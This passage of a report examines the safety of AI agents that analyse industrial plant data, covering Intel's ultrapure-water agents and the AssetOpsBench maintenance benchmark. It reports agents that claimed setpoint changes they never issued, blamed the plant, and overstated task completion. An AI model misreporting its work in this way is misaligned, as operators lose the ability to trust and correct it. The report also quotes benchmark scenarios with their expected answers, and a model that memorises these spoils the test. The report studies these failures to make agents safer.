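# Safety and Assurance of AI Agents That Read Industrial Process Data and Propose Actions

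## What industrial agents do and how they differ from chat assistants

An industrial agent is an AI system that reads a plant's data through software tools over several steps and proposes or prepares actions. It is usually built on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Refineries, power stations, chip factories and waterworks have run on automatic control for decades, and agents are added on top of those control systems. Typically, an agent notices that a machine has started behaving abnormally, looks for the cause, checks whether a spare part is in stock, and drafts a repair job for an engineer to approve. The chip maker Intel, for instance, uses agents on its ultrapure-water and cooling equipment.

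*Industrial Agentic AI*, a survey by Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes current applications as early-stage and often tied to predefined workflows. According to a 2026 article in the trade outlet TechTarget, most industrial agents today coordinate work around the machines and do not control them.

### From a sensor to the purchasing system

In a hypothetical case, the vibration of a cooling-water pump in a chemical plant rises from 2.8 to 4.6 millimetres per second over nine days. No alarm sounds, because the alarm limit is 7.1.

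The number starts at a sensor, a device on the pump's bearing housing that turns movement into an electrical signal. A controller, a small and rugged industrial computer, reads the signal. It also runs the pump by comparing the measured water pressure with a target value, called the setpoint, and changing the motor speed to close the gap. Such loops run continuously, with cycles of milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US standards institute NIST. Nobody approves each adjustment, because the loops run too often for that to be possible.

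Operators watch and command the controllers through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software behind the control-room screens. The equivalent within a single site is often called a distributed control system. Sensors, controllers and SCADA are part of the plant's operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT.

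A historical database, which engineers call the historian, stores the plant's process data, the time-stamped readings from its sensors and control signals. Each reading is stored under a tag that names its sensor or signal. The maintenance system holds a register of equipment, notes from past repairs, and work orders, which are formal instructions to inspect, repair or replace something. One work order, fourteen months old, is for a new bearing on this pump. The purchasing system lists stock levels, suppliers and delivery times. The store has no spare bearing, and the supplier needs five weeks to deliver one.

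In *AssetOpsBench*, a test of agents on maintenance tasks, Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) say a main reason to use agents is that this information is scattered, and engineers and operators struggle to combine it in time to make decisions. The agent usually runs some distance from the machine. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with the US agency CISA and seven others, arranges plant systems in levels, from sensors at the bottom to business networks at the top. It places predictive models mostly in the lower levels and language models mostly in the business levels, where they may work on data exported from the operational technology (OT) network. An agent there reads a copy of the plant's data, and that copy can be late or have gaps.

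### The agent loop

By itself, a language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software treats some of that text as requests. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as one for the last thirty days of data from one tag. The software runs the query and adds the result to the model's input. The model interprets the result and makes further requests as needed, until it proposes something or reaches a limit on steps.

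In the pump example, a rule in the monitoring software might detect the nine-day climb in vibration and start the agent. The agent calls an anomaly detection tool, which finds departures from normal behaviour, whatever their cause, and flags the climb. Pumps shake more when they turn faster, so the agent checks the motor speed, which has not changed. The agent then finds in old work orders that vibration rose in much the same way before the last bearing failed. It infers that bearing wear is the root cause, the underlying fault behind the abnormal readings. Another tool estimates the bearing's remaining useful life, the time until it fails or needs replacement, at four to eight weeks. Delivery takes five weeks, so the agent drafts a proposal to order the bearing today and fit it on arrival.

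Each of these steps is a guess that may be wrong. A loose foundation bolt can also increase vibration, and if the agent misdiagnoses it as a bearing fault, the plant buys a bearing it does not need while the bolt keeps loosening.

Real runs can include mistaken tool calls. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) gave language models read-only access to the records of a low-humidity air-handling plant at a Korean research institute. In one diagnosis, the model made twelve tool calls. Five fetched plant data and seven queried a structured description of the plant. Two of those seven queries were for entries that do not exist.

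### Four levels of authority

How much an error in such a run matters depends on what the agent may do with its conclusion.

| Level | What the agent may do | On the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Query data and report what it finds | Posts a note that vibration has risen for nine days |
| Propose | Draft a specific action for a person to carry out | Drafts a work order for a new bearing |
| Act after approval | Carry out the action once a named person accepts it | Orders the bearing when the engineer clicks "accept" |
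| Act alone | Carry out the action without asking, usually within fixed limits | Lowers the pump's speed setpoint |

Human approval, the step at which a named person must accept a proposal before it takes effect, looks much the same at the two middle levels, but the work that follows differs. An engineer who has to enter the order by hand may notice a wrong part number or quantity that an engineer who only clicks a button might miss.

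The levels apply to actions, so one agent can hold several at once. For example, it might have read-only access to the controllers but be free to act alone in the maintenance system. The levels also depend on the agent's software permissions, regardless of its instructions. An agent told never to buy anything can still do so if it has a working login to the purchasing system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) makes the general point that an agent's privileges directly determine the level of risk it can introduce.

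An agent's authority to act is separate from its capability. Ren and colleagues sort industrial agents into five capability levels, from single-tool assistance to self-improving agents. A plant can limit a very capable agent to read-only access or let a weak one act, though the second choice is less wise.

### How a proposal does harm

An agent that only proposes actions does not operate the plant itself, but its proposals may become work orders that send people to open, isolate and reassemble equipment that can be pressurized, hot or filled with toxic material.

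A recent accident that did not involve AI shows what can go wrong on that path. On October 10, 2024, contract workers at the PEMEX Deer Park refinery in Texas were supposed to open a flange, a bolted pipe joint, on a cleared line. They instead opened one about five feet away, on a line full of pressurized hydrogen sulfide, and two workers died. *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Investigation Report on Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release* (2026) traces the mistake to poor identification of the equipment. Drawings and flange lists did not distinguish nearly identical pipe segments, and the tag on the correct flange was out of view. The work permit covered several jobs with different hazards, and the workers overlooked a written instruction to stop and fetch an operator.

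An agent that drafts a work order specifies which machine and part need work and what to do first. If it confuses a pump with its twin on the standby line, human checks are supposed to catch the error but sometimes don't. Maintenance is also a significant source of danger. In *A study of maintenance-related major accident cases in the 21st century* (2014), Okoh and Haugen reviewed 183 major accidents involving hydrocarbons and hazardous chemicals and linked 44 percent of them to maintenance.

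Bad timing can do as much damage as a bad repair. A proposal to let a bearing run until the autumn shutdown is easy to accept because nobody has to do anything.

### Compared with a chat assistant

Industrial agents and chat assistants overlap, since chat assistants also call tools and many industrial agents have a chat window. They differ in how their work starts, what it depends on, and who can tell when it has gone wrong.

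A person who types a question to a chat assistant is there to read the answer. An industrial agent often starts when the data meets a condition, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre calls a trigger. The person who wrote the trigger, perhaps months earlier, decided what the agent would be asked, and there may be no one waiting for its answer.

An industrial agent's input is mostly numbers that mean little on their own. A vibration of 4.6 millimetres per second can be good or bad depending on the machine, its speed, the sensor's position and last week's readings. A value of zero can come from a stopped pump or a failed sensor. In the plant that Joo and Kim studied, the relative-humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5 percent, where the plant mostly operates. One dew-point sensor there reads high, so the operators ignore it.

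Facts like these are in the plant's own records, if anywhere, and a model cannot learn them from general training. Patel and colleagues reviewed a catalogue of 135 public industrial datasets and found only one with any work orders or operational context. Joo and Kim tested how much such knowledge helps by replaying nine tasks from a plant's history, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one task, a drying unit had stopped twice off schedule, which looked like a fault, but the unit's own automatic control had stopped it. Four models avoided the tempting answer in about 60 percent of trials when given only tag names and units, and in about 80 percent when the prompt included a written description of the plant. Nine tasks at one plant is a small sample, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 3 to 38 percentage points.

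An agent may not use the records it has access to. In the same study, the models could search the plant's operating journal, where staff had written up past incidents, but they called the search tool in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. For one incident, an oscillation in the drying unit, the average score was 0.64 when the relevant entry was in the searchable journal and 0.92 when the researchers put it in the prompt. I would not read much into the exact figures, but scores were higher with the entry in the prompt for all four incidents the researchers tested.

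A mistake in a plant has physical results that can appear months later, whereas a wrong answer in a chat window is usually noticed soon or does little damage. CSB's *BP Texas City, TX Refinery Fire* (2006) describes how a maintenance contractor, reassembling a heat exchanger early in 2005, swapped two pipe elbows of identical size. One was alloy steel and the other carbon steel, which look identical. Hot hydrogen slowly weakened the carbon steel elbow until it burst that July, and the fire caused a reported $30 million in damage. The refinery owned an instrument that quickly distinguishes the two steels, but its procedures did not require the test during maintenance.

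Users also have trouble checking what an agent tells them, because they must go back to the same scattered data. Joo and Kim let agents change setpoints on the live plant in 14 runs. In at least four, the agents reported changes they had not made. One agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five setpoint changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back. Twice it found that the setpoint had not moved and attributed this to the plant. An operator reading only the agent's messages would have had little reason for suspicion. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, also makes operators less likely to verify such messages.

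Finally, an industrial agent can do harm by failing to warn of a fault, because operators who have come to rely on it may not notice the fault themselves. Making the agent more sensitive reduces missed faults but increases false alarms. Suppose a site has 1,000 pumps, five of which develop a fault in a given month, and a detector catches 90 percent of faults and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of healthy pumps. The engineers would get four or five true alarms and about twenty false ones. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that false alarms distract operators and can cause unnecessary downtime, so the plant has to balance missed faults against false alarms.

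### Safety, security, verification and assurance

In industrial use, safety means that equipment does not injure people or damage property or the environment. Security means protecting information and computers against misuse, so that data stays confidential, unaltered and available. An agent that misreads a vibration trend creates a safety problem even when no intruder is involved. If an intruder takes over the agent's purchasing login, that is a security problem, and it becomes a safety problem too if the wrong bearing arrives.

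Verification is checking that an output or a system meets a stated requirement. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the language model proposes a way to recover from a fault, and a separate validator checks every proposal against rules or a simulation before any equipment moves. The simulation may be a digital twin, a model of specific equipment that the plant keeps up to date with that equipment's data. Many plants have no such model, as the dissertation *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) acknowledges. Verification also covers only the stated requirement, so a new pump speed can pass a check that it lies within limits even though the problem is in another pump.

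Assurance is the wider task of giving justified confidence, through argument and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The use matters because evidence that an agent summarizes vibration trends well supports letting it write summaries but does little to justify letting it change a setpoint.

### The safety instrumented system and its limits

Plants with dangerous processes commonly have a separate, simple and tested safety instrumented system that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. According to NIST, its usual parts are sensors, a logic solver that applies the limits, and final elements such as valves. For example, if cooling flow to a reactor falls too low, the system shuts off the feed, whether the cause is a broken pump, a failed controller or a bad setpoint that an agent proposed.

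Separation keeps a failure in the ordinary control system from also disabling the protection. Simplicity lets engineers test each threshold in advance, which nobody can do for everything a language model might write. The separation is not always complete, because some newer designs exchange data with the control system or share a device with it.

The protection covers only events that engineers identified beforehand and gave a sensor and a limit. Much of an industrial agent's advice concerns other problems. The low-flow trip protects the reactor but not the pump's bearing. At Texas City, the line's normal heat and pressure were enough to destroy the wrong elbow, so a limit on either would have given no warning.

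Slow damage is even harder to detect because often no instrument measures it. In June 2019, a corroded pipe elbow ruptured at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery, causing a release and explosions that let out over 5,000 pounds of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid, according to CSB (2022). Inspectors had checked parts of that piping circuit as recently as 2018, but WHYY's *Chemical Safety Board says PES refinery explosion ‘did not have to happen’* reported that the elbow that failed had gone 45 years without a corrosion inspection. An agent that searched the circuit's records could have found recent inspections and no sign of trouble.

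## Intel's agents for ultrapure water and cooling equipment

Chip factories wash silicon wafers many times during production, and traces of organic material in the water can ruin the wafers. Intel's ultrapure water must contain less than 0.7 parts per billion of organic carbon, and exceeding that limit can halt lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on the wafers. A failure in the chillers or in the gas or chemical supplies can also stop a factory.

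*From Automation to Autonomy* (Bradley, Athawale and Sampathkumaran, 2026) describes how Intel is putting AI agents on its ultrapure water and cooling equipment. All three writers work on industrial automation at Intel, and their white paper invites other manufacturers to request a consultation or pilot. Some of the software comes from Seeq, a US company whose tools let engineers search, plot and monitor process data. Seeq also sells Agent Q, a language-model agent that coordinates other agents. Seeq says more than a thousand Intel engineers and operators are getting access to the combined system.

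Intel built the system in stages. It began collecting sensor data in one place in 2020 and joining that data to maintenance records in 2023, then piloted predictive models for water and chillers in 2024 and 2025. Agents are the fourth stage, which Intel was still starting when the white paper came out in January 2026. The paper therefore describes both equipment that was already running and a design that Intel had yet to finish.

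### One event, from sensor to work order

The water passes through beds of small resin beads that capture contaminants until they are full. Suppose organic carbon downstream of one bed rises from 0.30 to 0.42 parts per billion in a week, still within the limit.

Small computers near the equipment gather readings every 5 to 10 seconds, align their timestamps and label each reading with the equipment it came from. Every signal's name follows one company-wide scheme. Bradley and colleagues say this naming work sped up their adoption of AI more than anything else. That is plausible, since an agent can't compare two resin beds without knowing which signals belong to each.

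In the white paper's flow diagram, an event agent detects the rise and passes it to a sentinel agent, which opens a record. In Seeq's *From Insight to Action*, which describes the workflow at Intel, the equivalent record holds the main tag, the other contributing tags, the site and the equipment type.

A diagnostic agent then proposes causes and requests evidence. The resin might be nearly full, the incoming water might be dirtier than usual, or the carbon analyser might have drifted. To help choose between these causes, a context agent fetches operating documents and maintenance history, such as the date of the last resin change. A field agent can send a robotic dog. Intel already uses an inspection robot named Chip, which once detected hot water moving through a pump that was switched off. Technicians then found a failed gasket, according to Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era*.

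Next, a planner agent checks parts, looks for conflicts with other work, and recommends an action such as replacing the resin on Thursday. The recommendation waits in a queue until an engineer approves it, rejects it, or adds information and questions. After approval, an action agent creates the work order. A learning agent collects the engineers' responses and uses them to tune detection of later events.

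An early mistake can look more convincing by the time it reaches the engineer. If the analyser has drifted and the context agent misses its calibration record, the diagnostic agent favours the resin as the cause, the planner finds a delivery slot for new resin, and the engineer receives a coherent case for replacing a good bed. Blaming the analyser when the contamination is real would be worse. The tuning step may also teach the system to ignore real warnings if engineers reject alerts when they are busy. Bradley and colleagues do not explain how the learning agent tells whether an alert was rejected because it was wrong or because it was inconvenient.

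### Statistical models and language models

Detection in this chain is statistical. One method uses a linear model to forecast a signal's normal trend, then a neural network to learn patterns in what the forecast missed. Together, the predictive models produce an anomaly score, an estimate of remaining useful life in days, and labels for the probable cause. Once engineers stop changing such a model, it gives the same output for the same data, so they can test it on last year's readings and count its errors.

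The white paper doesn't name a language model. Intel builds its agents with LangGraph, a framework commonly used for language-model agents, but Bradley and colleagues also use the word "agent" for components that run forecasting models. Seeq distinguishes more clearly between language models and other methods. It says language models are good at searching documents, summarizing evidence and communicating with users, but should not replace the statistical methods, control logic and process knowledge that determine whether a conclusion is valid. A knowledge agent retrieves the relevant procedure and links to the original document so that the engineer can check the recommendation against it.

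According to Seeq's product guide *Agent Q*, the agent writes and runs its own Python code to analyse process data. A language model therefore chooses which weeks to compare and which readings to leave out. Users can open the code and the intermediate tables, which is a safeguard if they have the time and skill to read them. Elsewhere in its documentation, Seeq acknowledges that its AI assistant can give wrong answers, including formula functions that do not exist. An invented function causes an error message, but code that drops the three worst hours of data runs normally and produces a chart that makes the process look better than it was.

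The language model behind the assistant can also change. When a provider retires a model or it becomes unavailable, Seeq's standard product automatically sends requests to the next model on a list, so a workflow could later run on a different model from the one engineers tested. Intel may have its own arrangement, since customers can connect their own model provider.

### The anomaly index

Intel decides which anomalies deserve attention using an index from 0 to 100 that combines three outlier-detection methods. The first, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a reading as unusual if only a few splits are needed to isolate it. The second, DBSCAN, groups readings that lie close together and flags those outside every group.

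The third is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a reading lies from the average while allowing for how the measurements normally move together. For a set of measurements *x* with average *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much each pair varies together, the distance is

*D* = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

If the flow through a filter and the pressure drop across it have a correlation of 0.9, and both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, *D* is about 1.5. If the flow is instead 1.5 standard deviations above average and the pressure drop 1.5 below, *D* is about 6.7. Separate alarm limits on each measurement might pass both cases, but the second could mean a torn filter.

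An index above 70 triggers an investigation and one above 85 triggers an alert. Above 95, the software can automatically take an action such as creating a work order. Bradley and colleagues do not give the formula that combines the three methods' scores, which can change the response. If the methods score an event at 98, 70 and 60, the average is 76, which triggers an investigation. Using the highest score instead gives 98, which could lead to a work order.

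The index measures how unusual a reading is. A score of 95 does not mean a 95 percent chance of a fault, and it doesn't indicate how much damage a fault would do. A chiller restarting after maintenance can produce very unusual readings even though nothing is wrong with it. A dead sensor can also produce extreme readings, so some of the events in the top band, where the software may act without human approval, are likely to be instrument failures.

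Ordinary wear may never look unusual, because resin always fills up and a bed can do so on schedule. Intel therefore uses a second trigger, which generates a work order when the estimated remaining life falls below a threshold that allows for delivery time.

The thresholds also adapt to operating conditions, and Intel's chilled-water models keep relearning what is normal without manual recalibration. This should reduce false alarms when the seasons change or production rises, but a model could gradually relearn a deteriorating machine's readings as normal. The usual protection is to also keep a fixed reference, such as the machine's performance when new. Bradley and colleagues don't mention a fixed reference for these models, although the digital twins in their design use factory specifications and could provide one.

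### Whether work orders need approval

The white paper is inconsistent about when human approval is required. In their walkthrough of an event, Bradley and colleagues write that the action agent drafts the work order and that human approval is required. But they also write that an index above 95 can trigger the creation of a work order, and that the software generates work orders automatically when remaining life crosses its threshold. In another passage, they describe human review of AI recommendations before operational action, then specify that high-risk actions, such as chemical, electrical and environmental work, require approval.

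Other accounts also differ on the human role. *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감* (이, 2026), in the Korean newspaper ETNews, reports that the system makes a work order after an engineer approves. The industry association SEMI (2026), on its page for a webinar by Intel and Seeq, promises human oversight in every step. By contrast, Seeq's *Accelerating Semiconductor Manufacturing Efficiency with Advanced Analytics* (2025) describes automatic work orders at Intel for cases that need a specific job plan. Seeq's *From Monitoring to Decision Intelligence*, a 2026 post aimed at data centres, says Intel's agents have autonomy to trigger work orders, among other things.

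Two arrangements would reconcile most of these accounts. The software might create every work order as a draft that nobody acts on until an engineer releases it. Alternatively, routine jobs with a standard plan might proceed without review while unfamiliar ones wait in the queue. The second fits more of the evidence, including Seeq's remark that the user remains responsible for validation "when the workflow requires it", but neither company states the rule in these accounts.

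Depending on how a plant sets up its maintenance system, a live work order can reserve parts and send a technician to open equipment, while a draft does neither. The agents also cannot change or delete existing work orders, according to *Modernizing Facility Operations with Condition-Based Maintenance and Agent Q* (Ogunseye, 2026), a presentation by an Intel software engineer. This stops an agent from cancelling somebody's repair, but it also means a person has to correct or delete any order that an agent creates by mistake. For example, if an anomaly lasts for days and the index crosses 95 several times, the software could create several orders for one fault. The agents can look up existing orders, so Intel could prevent these duplicates by having them check for an earlier order first.

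A rule that requires approval only for high-risk actions also depends on who decides which actions are high-risk. Engineers can inspect a fixed list of such actions. If an agent judges the risk instead, the approval step relies on the system it is supposed to check, and a resin change that the agent labels routine would never reach a reviewer. Bradley and colleagues do not specify which method Intel uses.

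Their reported speeds suggest that some actions go through without review. They write that the full cycle from perception to action takes minutes for supervisory actions and milliseconds for non-critical processes, which is too fast for anyone to review a proposal. But the millisecond figure is hard to reconcile with data that arrive every 5 to 10 seconds, so it may cover only the messages between programs or the fast control that runs beside the machines.

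Intel logs each action that goes through the approval queue, with details of the model and its confidence. Those logs could show how long engineers spend on each proposal and how many they reject, which matters because approval protects the plant only if engineers catch the wrong recommendations.

### Whether the agents can control equipment

The white paper also describes a way for the agents to act on equipment. In its action tier, operations adjust setpoints and control valves through the command-line interface of SCADA, the plant's supervisory control software. The flow diagram lists "executes command and control" among the action agent's tasks. Five months later, however, Ogunseye told a Seeq conference that the agents cannot interface directly with equipment controls or safety systems.

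Most likely, the January paper describes the design Intel is working towards and the June slides describe the agents then in service. Intel's roadmap supports this reading, since its goal is "lights-out" facilities, which run largely without staff on site, by 2029–2030.

The two documents may also describe different software. Seeq's *From Insight to Impact* (2025) summarizes a talk by Bradley and mentions that Intel had deployed its first closed-loop automation system. A closed loop normally means that software measures a result and adjusts the equipment without a person's involvement, which doesn't require a language model. Intel could therefore have an automatic loop on, say, a chiller while not letting its language-model agents control equipment. The summary doesn't identify the equipment, and Bradley and his co-authors also use "closed loop" for feeding results back into a database, so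 this is weak evidence of direct control.

The June limit seems to come more from Intel's choices than from the product. When Seeq launched Agent Q commercially in March 2026, it advertised connections that let agents start workflows and automate actions in a customer's other systems (Seeq, 2026). It matters for safety whether Intel enforces the limit through the agents' software permissions or only through their instructions, but Ogunseye does not specify which in the slides.

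### The reported results

All the performance figures come from Intel or Seeq. The table lists the main ones from the white paper and includes later descriptions where they differ.

| Result | Status | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| 30% faster anomaly detection in ultrapure water | A result of early deployments in the white paper, a projection on SEMI's page | Detection times before and after, number of events |
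| False positive rate down 82% in water monitoring | A result | The rate before and after, missed faults |
| 15–20% less technician workload | A result in the white paper, a projection on SEMI's page | Which tasks count, how Intel measured the time |
| 120,000 labour hours saved a year | "More than" this in the summary, "up to" this in the body, later an estimate and a projection | A count of tasks and the time saved on each |
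| $7.5 million saved a year in ultrapure water | An estimate of future savings | Number and cost of the breaches avoided |
| 15% better energy efficiency in chilled water | A result | Weather, cooling load and period of comparison |

Percentages like these mean little without a baseline. A detector that is 30 percent faster might give its warning in seven minutes instead of ten, or in seven days instead of ten. Bradley and colleagues compare the new system with "traditional automation systems" but give no times for either. They also report that prediction accuracy in water monitoring improved by 68 percent, measured by root mean square error (a typical size of the gap between forecast and outcome), but they don't give the error itself or its unit.

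The white paper reports no missed-fault rate for water monitoring, so readers can't tell how much of the 82 percent drop in false positives came from a better model. Raising the alarm threshold can produce the same drop, but the system then misses more faults. Missed faults and false alarms are also hard to count once a plant acts on the model's predictions. If technicians replace a resin bed early, they can't know when it would have failed unless they test how much capacity the old resin had left.

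The $7.5 million estimate depends on a similar guess about what would have happened otherwise. According to Seeq, Bradley has said a facilities failure can cost up to millions of dollars an hour in lost output. At that rate, avoiding a few hours of stoppage would account for the whole sum, so assuming one more or one fewer breach could double the estimate or erase it.

Seeq's marketing presents these results without the same caution. Its page about critical facilities monitoring describes the $7.5 million as annual savings from the 30 percent faster detection, but the white paper attributes the estimate to the whole water-monitoring system, which forecasts resin exhaustion up to 90 days ahead instead of 30. Seeq's *Industrial AI for High-Tech and Semiconductor Manufacturing* changes the workload figure from 15 to 20 percent to just 20 percent, under the heading "Realized Customer Business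 Impact". Seeq gave the return on investment as 15 to 20 percent in December 2025, but in 2026 it described a lower figure, 10 to 15 percent, as a target.

It is unclear how much of this the agents achieved. 이 credits the gains to eight months of running several agents under Seeq's coordination, which puts the start around late February 2026. But the same figures had already appeared in the white paper in January. Several came from forecasting models and from joining databases, work Intel did before the agent stage. In another 2026 post, Seeq described Intel as just getting started with advanced AI workflows.

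The June presentation has two more modest examples. Intel used to replace resin when it reached 85 percent of its capacity and now uses a 30-day forecast, which Ogunseye says saves about 15 percent in labour and 15 percent in materials. It also used to service compressors once or twice a year as though they ran all the time. Servicing them by actual running hours saves about $600,000 a year. These savings are plausible because the mechanism is simple, but an hour counter would be enough to schedule the compressor servicing. Pump failure detection was still on the list of applications to build.

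### How many alerts are false

The white paper's most useful error figures are for a detector that combines statistical control charts with neural networks. It catches more than 97 percent of anomalies, has a false positive rate below 5 percent, and warns two to five days earlier than before. The false positive rate usually means the share of healthy cases that a detector wrongly flags.

Both rates sound good, but real faults are rare. Suppose the detector makes 10,000 checks and 10 of them involve a real fault.

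| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 9.7 | 0.3 | 10 |
| No fault | up to 499.5 | at least 9,490.5 | 9,990 |

There would be up to about 500 false alerts and about 10 true ones, so an engineer might have to review around 50 alerts to find one fault. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent. If faults were more common, with 100 in the 10,000 checks, about one alert in six would be real even at the original false positive rate.

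Bradley and colleagues do not define what counts as one check, so their published rates don't show whether engineers would trust the detector or soon mute it. If a check is a single ten-second reading, one signal produces 8,640 checks a day and up to 432 false alerts. If it is one machine for one day, a site with 1,000 machines gets up to 50 false alerts a day. Some people also use "false positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that are wrong. In that case, there would be about one false alert for every 20 true ones.

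Software can merge repeated flags from one event, and the index thresholds can filter out weak ones, so not every flag has to reach a person. Agents could help most with the rest, because looking into an alert takes them little effort. Seeq says engineers in chip factories receive thousands of anomaly emails a day and spend much of their effort assembling data from different systems.

The benefit depends on how often the agents make mistakes. Suppose they correctly dismiss 95 percent of the false alerts in the example and wrongly dismiss 5 percent of the true ones. Engineers would then see about 25 false alerts and 9 true ones, a far better mix, and the plant would miss about half a fault more. If the agents wrongly dismissed 30 percent of the true alerts, the mix would look almost as good to engineers, but the plant would miss about three faults out of ten. Intel could estimate how often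 the agents dismiss true alerts by having engineers review a random sample of the dismissed alerts, but the white paper reports no such check.

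## AssetOpsBench: testing agents on maintenance tasks

Nobody outside Intel can check its error rates, because the company has not published the underlying data. A public benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with agreed answers, makes such checks possible. IBM researchers spent 18 months working with reliability engineers to build AssetOpsBench, which has 141 tasks about cooling equipment in a real data centre.

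Patel and colleagues published scores for seven language models, all from 2025 or earlier. Those scores are now out of date, but other teams kept using and extending the benchmark through 2026, and the failures they found are still informative.

### The data and the four agents

The benchmark's sensor data come from four chillers, which produce cold water, and two air handling units, which blow cooled air through the building. It includes 2.3 million readings, about 4,200 work orders spanning 11 years, and 53 records of how parts fail and what signs appear beforehand. Patel and colleagues kept the gaps, flat stretches and late paperwork of the original systems because agents in a plant would encounter them too.

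Four specialist agents divide up the work.

| Agent | Job | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Finds equipment and fetches readings | Download a chiller's water temperatures for one evening |
| Failure modes | Links possible faults to the sensors that could reveal them | Find the best sensor for an overheating compressor |
| Time series | Forecasts readings and detects anomalies | Predict a chiller's energy use next week |
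| Work orders | Analyses past repairs and recommends new ones | Group repairs on one chiller that fall within two weeks |

The work-order agent writes and runs its own Python code, while the other three call fixed tools. Of the 141 tasks, 99 need one specialist agent and 42 need several.

### A forecast that nobody should make

In scenario 507, a user asks for the predicted energy consumption of Chiller 9 for the week of April 27, 2020. The agent has to find the chiller at the right site, work out that "energy consumption" refers to the power input signal, and fetch its history. The power input reads 0.0 from April 20 to 25 because the chiller was off. The correct answer is that there is not enough data for a forecast.

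An agent can easily get this wrong without any visible error. A forecasting tool that receives a column of zeros will usually return more zeros, which the agent can present as a prediction that the chiller will use no power.

Scenario 511 has almost the same wording. The user asks for a forecast for the following week, based on data from the week of April 27, but the expected answer is a forecast. The chiller had presumably restarted, so a prediction of zero in scenario 507 would also have been inaccurate. An agent can't pass both tasks by always forecasting or always refusing.

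The expected answers also have weaknesses. The chillers have a separate run-status signal that would help tell a stopped chiller from a dead sensor, but the expected answer to 507 does not require the agent to check it. The expected answer to 511 includes recovering from initial analysis errors, which seems to describe one particular run. Under a strict reading, an agent that made no errors would not fully match that answer.

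### Working step by step or planning ahead

Patel and colleagues compared two ways of coordinating the specialist agents. In the step-by-step arrangement, a supervising model calls one agent, reads its answer, and decides what to do next. In the plan-ahead arrangement, a model writes the whole plan at the start, a second model reviews it, and software passes each step to the right agent.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 completed 65 percent of tasks when it worked step by step and 38 percent when it planned ahead. No model completed more than 70 percent working step by step, and the best score for planning ahead was 46 percent.

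Scenario 507 suggests why planning ahead did worse. The agent must fetch the data to learn that the chiller was off, and by then its plan already includes a forecasting step. GPT-4.1 also took fewer steps when it planned ahead, averaging 2.6 on single-specialist tasks against 6.0 in the other arrangement.

Better coordination can recover part of the loss. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) brings together fourteen unpublished follow-up studies. In one, on power transformers, the pass rate rose from 43.2 to 55.5 percent when the team changed only how the agent planned and checked its work.

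Other parts of the set-up matter just as much. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick completed 59 percent of tasks when it supervised specialists but only 27 percent when it had to use all the tools itself. On 65 of the simpler tasks, GPT-4.1 averaged about 80 percent with worked examples in its prompt and 33 percent without them. A benchmark score therefore measures the whole system, and a plant that keeps the model but changes the prompt can't assume the score still applies.

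Two smaller models did far better on sensor-data tasks than on work-order tasks. IBM's Granite 3.3 8B completed 15 of 20 sensor-data tasks but only 2 of 36 work-order tasks. Llama 3.3 70B completed 12 and 7, respectively. An average over all tasks would hide the poor work-order results, which matter because an agent's mistakes in work orders can send people to open equipment.

Results also varied widely between types of equipment. The completion rate was 26.7 percent on a set of tasks about compressor faults in metro trains and nearly perfect on an IBM dataset from a system already in production. The metro set has only 15 tasks, so 26.7 percent means 4 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 52 percent. IBM has not released the 42 tasks in the production set, so outsiders can't check that result.

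### How a language model marks the answers

Marking thousands of free-text answers by hand would take too long, so Patel and colleagues used Llama 4 Maverick as a judge. The judge receives the question, the expected answer, the agent's reasoning and its final response. It grades whether the agent completed the task, used the right data and produced the right kind of result. It does not query the sensor data itself.

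To choose and test the judge, the team had four experts mark 40 tasks. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts on 69 percent of judgements, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The team chose Maverick because it agreed more closely with the experts. Its reported kappas are 0.79 on data retrieval and 0.71 on checking results, but only 0.62 on task completion, the headline measure.

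Patel and colleagues don't make entirely clear whose ratings these kappas compare. They describe the kappas as agreement among evaluators and write that four experts assessed each task. But they also report 240 expert answers in total, which is exactly one answer to each of six questions on 40 tasks. Probably each expert marked ten different tasks, and the kappas compare the judge with one expert per task. If so, the study doesn't show how often two experts would disagree.

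Patel and colleagues also ran the judge five times on each answer, and its judgments matched about 97 percent of the time. That shows consistency, but a judge that misinterprets a task can make the same error in every run.

Fixed checks written in code avoid some of these problems. *PHMForge* (Li and Feng, 2026) uses them to mark 99 expert-written tasks on predicting equipment failures. A comparison on 30 of those tasks supports this choice. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues report that a language-model judge scored 0.61 on a measure of agreement, while human experts scored between 0.74 and 0.82 with each other. However, fixed checks work best when the answer is a number or a category, and they are harder to write for a recommendation that could reasonably take several forms.

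### Overstated completion and other failures

Patel and colleagues collected 881 runs of the step-by-step arrangement and automatically sorted the failures in them. They began with a published list of 14 failure types, then allowed up to two new types per run. The new types included poor error recovery (160 cases), overstated completion (122) and unclear or superfluous output (110).

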